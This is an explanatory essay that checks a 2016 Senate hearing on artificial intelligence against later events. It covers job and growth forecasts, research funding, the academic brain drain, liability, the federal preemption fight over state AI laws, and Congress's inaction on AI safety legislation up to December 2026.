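Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked the question the witnesses found hardest to answer: "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Riley's *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* reported that he had truck drivers in mind. When Horvitz called for retraining, Nelson replied that perhaps truck drivers "don't want to be trained to work on a computer". Moore found it interesting that people worried about a lack of jobs when AI had such a shortage of trained workers.

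AI has not displaced truck drivers. Riley mentioned 1.7 million Americans in trucking jobs, and by 2024 the country had more than 2 million heavy-truck drivers. Driverless trucks began commercial deliveries in Texas in 2025, but on a small scale. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs instead sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Nelson's drivers had more reason to distrust the advice than was clear at the time, because AI has become best at work done on a computer.

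Several economic forecasts with target dates were circulating around the time of the hearing. In his opening statement, published by his office, Sen. Ted Cruz cited one on investment from the research firm Forrester and one on growth from Accenture. Forrester had also predicted that automation would eliminate 6% of American jobs within five years, and the consulting firm McKinsey had estimated that digital technology could add up to $2.2 trillion to annual GDP.

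| Forecast | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: investment in AI rises by more than 300% in a year | 2017 | Funding for AI start-ups rose 141%, by the research firm CB Insights' count | Probably wrong |
| Forrester: 6% of US jobs disappear | 2021 | Payrolls grew from about 145 million to 149 million, despite the pandemic | Almost certainly wrong |
| McKinsey: up to $2.2 trillion more US GDP a year | 2025 | GDP rose from about $18 trillion in 2015 to about $30 trillion, before adjusting for inflation | No fair score possible |
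| Accenture: annual growth rates double | 2035 | The US economy grew 2.8% in 2024 | Not yet due |

Payroll growth alone doesn't refute the jobs forecast, because the economy can lose jobs to machines while creating others. But a 6% loss would have been nearly 9 million jobs, and nobody has found losses to automation close to that. Riley also repeated an estimate that automation would replace five million American jobs by 2020. This appears to misstate a World Economic Forum forecast for 15 economies combined. US unemployment was 3.5% in early 2020, just before the pandemic.

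McKinsey's forecast is harder to check. It covered digital technology in general, including online job platforms and connected sensors, so AI was only part of it. The bigger difficulty is that McKinsey compared 2025 with a hypothetical 2025 in which businesses had made less use of that technology. GDP grew by far more than $2.2 trillion, but most of the increase was inflation and ordinary growth. Checking the forecast would require estimating how large the economy would have been otherwise, and that estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumptions used.

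Accenture's forecast will have the same problem in 2035, though a doubling of growth would be hard to miss. For the United States, Accenture forecast annual growth of 4.6% instead of 2.6%, which matches the "as much as 2 points" that Moore (2016) attributed to some economists. Halfway through the forecast period, growth hasn't clearly changed. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because Accenture expected much of the benefit late in the period and AI has improved fastest in the last two years.

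The newest labour figures are also undramatic. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, lower than in the month of the hearing, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so for now AI may have created more jobs than companies admit to cutting because of it.

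The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may blame AI for its layoffs because that sounds modern, while another may replace people with AI without saying so. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, which could matter more than layoffs now that hiring has stalled.

Evidence on productivity is strongest for individual tasks and weaker for broader measures of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the company didn't have to reverse a larger share of them. According to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied a wider group of programmers and found that AI raised coding activity by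 up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't keep pace.

Many of the gains from AI have been lost or delayed before reaching company accounts. CRA's account of the hearing included a promise of "trillions of dollars in return on investment", probably sooner than people thought. Ten years later, in *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Because the survey counts companies rather than dollars, it would miss very large gains at a few of them.

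None of these statistics can show what would have happened without AI. Researchers try to estimate this by comparing workers who are highly exposed to AI with similar workers who are less exposed, and so far their results disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covered 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

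Both results could be right, because Danish employers may have reacted differently, and an employer who stops hiring beginners doesn't change the pay of the people already there. The American result is more worrying for Nelson's question, because an occupation that stops taking on young people can shrink for years without any sudden displacement that senators would notice. But both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks than the chatbots those workers had.

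## Congress's framing, checked against what Congress did

Sen. Ted Cruz opened the hearing by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line and the internet. In the text his office published, he presented AI first as a source of growth and then as a contest between governments. He said the United States was "the preeminent leader", but that China, Russia and others wanted that position, and losing it could harm national security. He gave Congress the modest job of starting to learn about the technology. He mentioned privacy and "potential threats" but proposed nothing about either.

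Both parties could support this, since it required nobody to give anything up. CRA reported that other members echoed Cruz's worry about foreign competition and seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. The witnesses encouraged this worry about competition. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* quoted Moore as saying that China and India were "pumping out major scientists".

The warning about China was sound. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Russia never became a serious rival. Congress deserves only part of the credit for the remaining American lead. The Commerce Department imposed the toughest measure against China, the 2022 limits on advanced chip exports, using powers Congress gave it in 2018. Congress's largest contribution was the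 CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Cruz voted against and which provided about $52 billion, mostly to subsidise chip factories.

### Money for research

Brockman said the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and he asked Congress to maintain or increase that amount. According to press reports, he contrasted it with $8 billion from industry.

Federal spending did increase. For fiscal year 2025 the White House requested about $3.3 billion for AI research outside defence. This total and the earlier one cover somewhat different programmes, and inflation accounts for part of the rise, so real spending probably grew two- to threefold.

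Private money grew much faster. The AI Index counted $109 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2024. Most of that isn't research spending, so it isn't directly comparable to the $8 billion, but private spending is now far larger. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in 2025 that the company was spending more than $80 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in one year (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

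Congress also had a much higher target from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it had set up. In 2021 the commission recommended doubling non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Four senators from both parties repeated the figure in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and asked for emergency money to close the gap. It is now 2026, and spending has never come near that amount.

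Part of the explanation is that Congress can authorise spending without providing the money. The 2022 chips law authorised more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2024, but Congress then appropriated about $9 billion. The NSF pays for much of US university research in computer science. When the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, Congress refused, which met the "maintain" half of Brockman's request.

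Some smaller requests did better. Moore had asked for an "Open Knowledge Network", a public web of machine-readable facts that any AI developer could use. In 2023 the NSF and partner agencies put $26.7 million into a prototype.

The witnesses' case for public money looks weaker in one way than it did in 2016, because companies have paid for a great deal of basic research themselves. But they have also become less willing to publish it, so the better argument now is that public money pays for results everyone can read. Smith made a version of this argument in 2025, when he asked for more NSF funding.

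### Students and professors

Moore called the hiring situation "unsustainable". Companies were hiring away the academics who trained AI experts. Congress never created the star grants he proposed for leading professors. Instead, the NSF has funded more than two dozen AI institutes since 2020, typically with about $20 million each over five years. The institutes provide useful support for teams, but they don't give individual professors much reason to stay at a university.

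The drain of AI researchers from universities to industry continued. According to the AI Index, new AI PhDs in North America split about evenly between the two in 2011, but by 2022 about 71% went to industry and 20% to universities. Moore had written that it was "increasingly lucrative to abandon an academic position", and two years after the hearing he left Carnegie Mellon to run AI at Google's cloud business. Star grants might have kept some people at universities in 2016, but they would have had little chance of doing so by 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering individual researchers packages worth more than $100 million.

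The country may have come close to Moore's million students, if computer science counts. Surveys by Code.org, a non-profit that promotes the subject, suggest that about 6% of high-school students take a basic computer science course each year, which would be nearly a million. Few of those courses teach much AI. American universities awarded about 64,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2016 and more than 108,000 in 2022.

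Then, in 2026, enrolment in American computer science programmes fell. AI is a plausible cause, since it can now do much of the coding that companies used to give beginners. Stricter visa policy probably also contributed, because many graduate students in computing come from abroad.

Moore assumed that a shortage of experts meant a shortage of programmers in general. Companies still compete for the best researchers, while beginners struggle to find work. A 12-year-old who took up computing on Moore's advice in 2016 would have finished college in about 2026, a bad time to look for a first job. Nobody at the hearing could reasonably have known that, but it shows the risk of planning a workforce ten years ahead.

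Immigration policy moved away from what the witnesses wanted. Moore thought it essential to keep attracting talent from around the world, and Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, asked for the same thing in 2025. Companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners, and Congress has left the main annual cap on these visas at 85,000 for about two decades. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new applications.

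### Rules and liability

Moore's strongest warning was that "without progress on regulatory issues AI development will stagnate" or, more likely, move abroad. Congress passed no general AI law, and the American industry grew faster than almost anyone expected.

He seems to have had in mind machines such as driverless cars, which need permission to operate, unlike chatbots. Congress tried to write national rules for driverless cars, and the House passed a bill in 2017. John Thune and Gary Peters, who had both taken part in the hearing, sponsored the Senate version, which cleared the Commerce Committee but never got a floor vote. Companies went ahead under state rules in places such as Arizona, California and Texas. Moore had also praised the states as "laboratories of democracy", and that idea has held up better than his warning.

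Horvitz told the subcommittee that liability for harm done by AI was unsettled, and federal law still has no general rule. Courts apply state law on negligence and defective products, one case at a time. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay $243 million. Other companies can learn from such a verdict that they could lose too, but it doesn't bind other juries, and companies learn even less from settlements.

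Federal law does settle one narrow question. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Cruz sponsored with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress could agree quickly because the harm was obvious and no major company wanted to defend it.

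### The commission and the fight over state laws

Three of the four witnesses, Horvitz, Moore and Chien, later advised Congress at much greater length as members of the 15-person National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a White House coordinating office, supported research institutes and required the federal standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary guidance on AI risk. The act was close to what the witnesses had requested. It dealt mostly with research and coordination and imposed almost no requirements on companies.

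The legislative record isn't enough to trace these actions to the hearing. The witnesses repeated many recommendations from the White House report, so a law that resembles their testimony may owe more to the report. Congress created the commission through a defence bill, after China had published its plan. Anyone choosing AI experts in 2018 might have picked the head of a Microsoft lab and the dean of a leading computer science school, even if neither had testified. A sponsor's statement that the hearing prompted a bill would be better evidence, though not proof.

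The debate changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong called this "a notable shift in posture" in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025). Congress had not passed a licensing law in the meantime, so they were mostly resisting rules that did not yet exist.

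States had meanwhile begun to pass AI laws, and Republicans in Congress tried to block them through preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Cruz championed a version in the Senate, but after a compromise collapsed, he joined the 99 to 1 vote to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republicans were "again shopping language" for a ban. That attempt also failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel them by order.

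The most developed proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their 269-page draft, which covers AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years.

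Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office said in a document released with the draft that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft also leaves alone state laws about how people use AI, but those laws could be hard to separate from the ones it would override. A state rule about what chatbots may say to children concerns use, yet a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

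Brockman is now a major funder of one side in this dispute over who sets the rules. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) They also gave millions to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one national AI policy in place of separate state rules. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, which is one of the laws the Obernolte–Trahan draft would replace. Brockman hasn't reversed himself, since he never asked the Senate for binding safety rules in 2016, but he did tell senators that government and industry should work together on safety. The industry is divided, since Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side.

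### "Winning the AI Race"

On 8 May 2025 Cruz chaired another AI hearing, "Winning the AI Race", in the same room, now as head of the full Commerce Committee.

| Subject | Cruz in November 2016 | Cruz in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | A source of future growth | More than $1 trillion in new projects that year |
| Rivals | China, Russia and other governments | China, which America "has to beat" |
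| Congress's job | To learn | To pass a "light touch" law |
| Risks | Privacy and "potential threats" | Mainly overregulation |
| Chips | Faster processors, as one cause of progress | Export rules that could cost America markets |
| Europe and the states | Not mentioned | Europe as a warning, state rules as a burden |

The claims about growth and American leadership hardly changed, but the opening statement no longer mentioned Russia or privacy. The biggest change was in how Cruz used the China argument. In 2016 he gave it as a reason for Congress to pay attention, and the witnesses gave it as a reason to spend. By 2025 he was using it to argue against regulation. He called proposals for testing and official guidance "paternalism" and "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* shows how much higher he now said the stakes were.

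Energy was also a new topic, though mostly others raised it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said data centres might soon account for up to 12% of electricity demand. Smith said the country would need half a million new electricians over a decade. Altman recalled Brockman's range of ten to a hundred years for general AI and said OpenAI now expected to reach it during Trump's term.

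Cruz relied heavily on the example of the early internet, which he said had flourished because Washington left it alone. He described a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as lasting ten years, but Congress first enacted it for three years and extended it later. It also dealt only with taxes, so it is a poor precedent for blocking state safety laws. He also said that the American economy had been about the same size as Europe's in 1993 and was now more than 50% larger. That is about right at market exchange rates. After adjusting for price differences, the two are still nearly the same size, and the American population has grown much faster. The comparison therefore can't show that regulation held European technology companies back, though it may well have.

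### Who was not in the room

The 2016 panel included a university scientist and a NASA scientist, while all four witnesses in 2025 ran technology companies. Neither hearing had a witness from a trade union, a civil rights group or a state government, so nobody spoke for the people AI would be used on.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sent the 2016 subcommittee a letter for the record. The group asked for algorithmic transparency, meaning that people should be able to find out how an automated system reached a decision about them. A year later it repeated the request to a Senate committee and warned that many organisations relied on opaque techniques they didn't understand (EPIC, 2017). Earlier in 2017 it had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about a company's secret scoring of athletes.

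Horvitz also wanted AI systems to be explainable, but for a different reason from EPIC's. According to CRA, he said users wouldn't trust a recommendation from a black box. In lending, the user is the bank that buys the software, and it can demand an explanation or choose another product. EPIC was worried about the applicant the bank turns down, who can do neither.

Congress has passed no general law on the subject, though members have introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act several times since 2019. California now requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which is a small part of what EPIC wanted, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would override that law. EPIC's request has also become harder to meet. A rejected applicant would learn almost nothing from the published code of a large neural network, so a useful law today would probably have to require tests of how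 a system treats different people.

### Restraint or lost years

By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). They ranged from a federal testing programme to a compulsory "kill switch" for the most powerful models, and none had enough support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saying that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, was still working on a bill with Klobuchar. Two weeks later *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election.

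Democrats then won control of both chambers. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that they were debating how to set limits on AI in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027. Trump can veto whatever they pass. As of December 2026, the United States still has no general federal law on AI safety or liability.

Cruz would call this restraint, and he would have a decent case. A law written in 2017 would have been about driverless cars and image recognition. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and had to rework it after ChatGPT, because the draft barely covered general-purpose models. American companies kept their lead, but they already had it in 2016, along with more capital than their rivals and better access to chips, so nobody can tell how much the absence of federal rules helped. California has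 regulated AI more than most states, and the leading American labs are still based there.

The opposite view is that Congress wasted the years when rules were easiest to write. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a special committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He was writing to his party's leaders during a contest for the majority leader's job, and Democrats had not passed such a law either when they controlled the Senate from 2021 to 2024. Cantwell gave a more specific example, telling the 2025 hearing that the Commerce Committee had approved seven bills the year before, including measures on AI standards and scholarships, and that they died at the end of the session. She blamed Cruz for not being ready to negotiate.

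The argument that Congress lost years by waiting is strongest for modest measures, such as paying for independent testing, requiring companies to report serious accidents and hiring people who understood the technology. Congress didn't need to foresee ChatGPT to do any of these. In 2016 neither party had a fixed position on AI, and no super PAC was spending millions to influence the rules. The argument is weaker for detailed limits on AI models, because Congress would have been guessing at what to limit.
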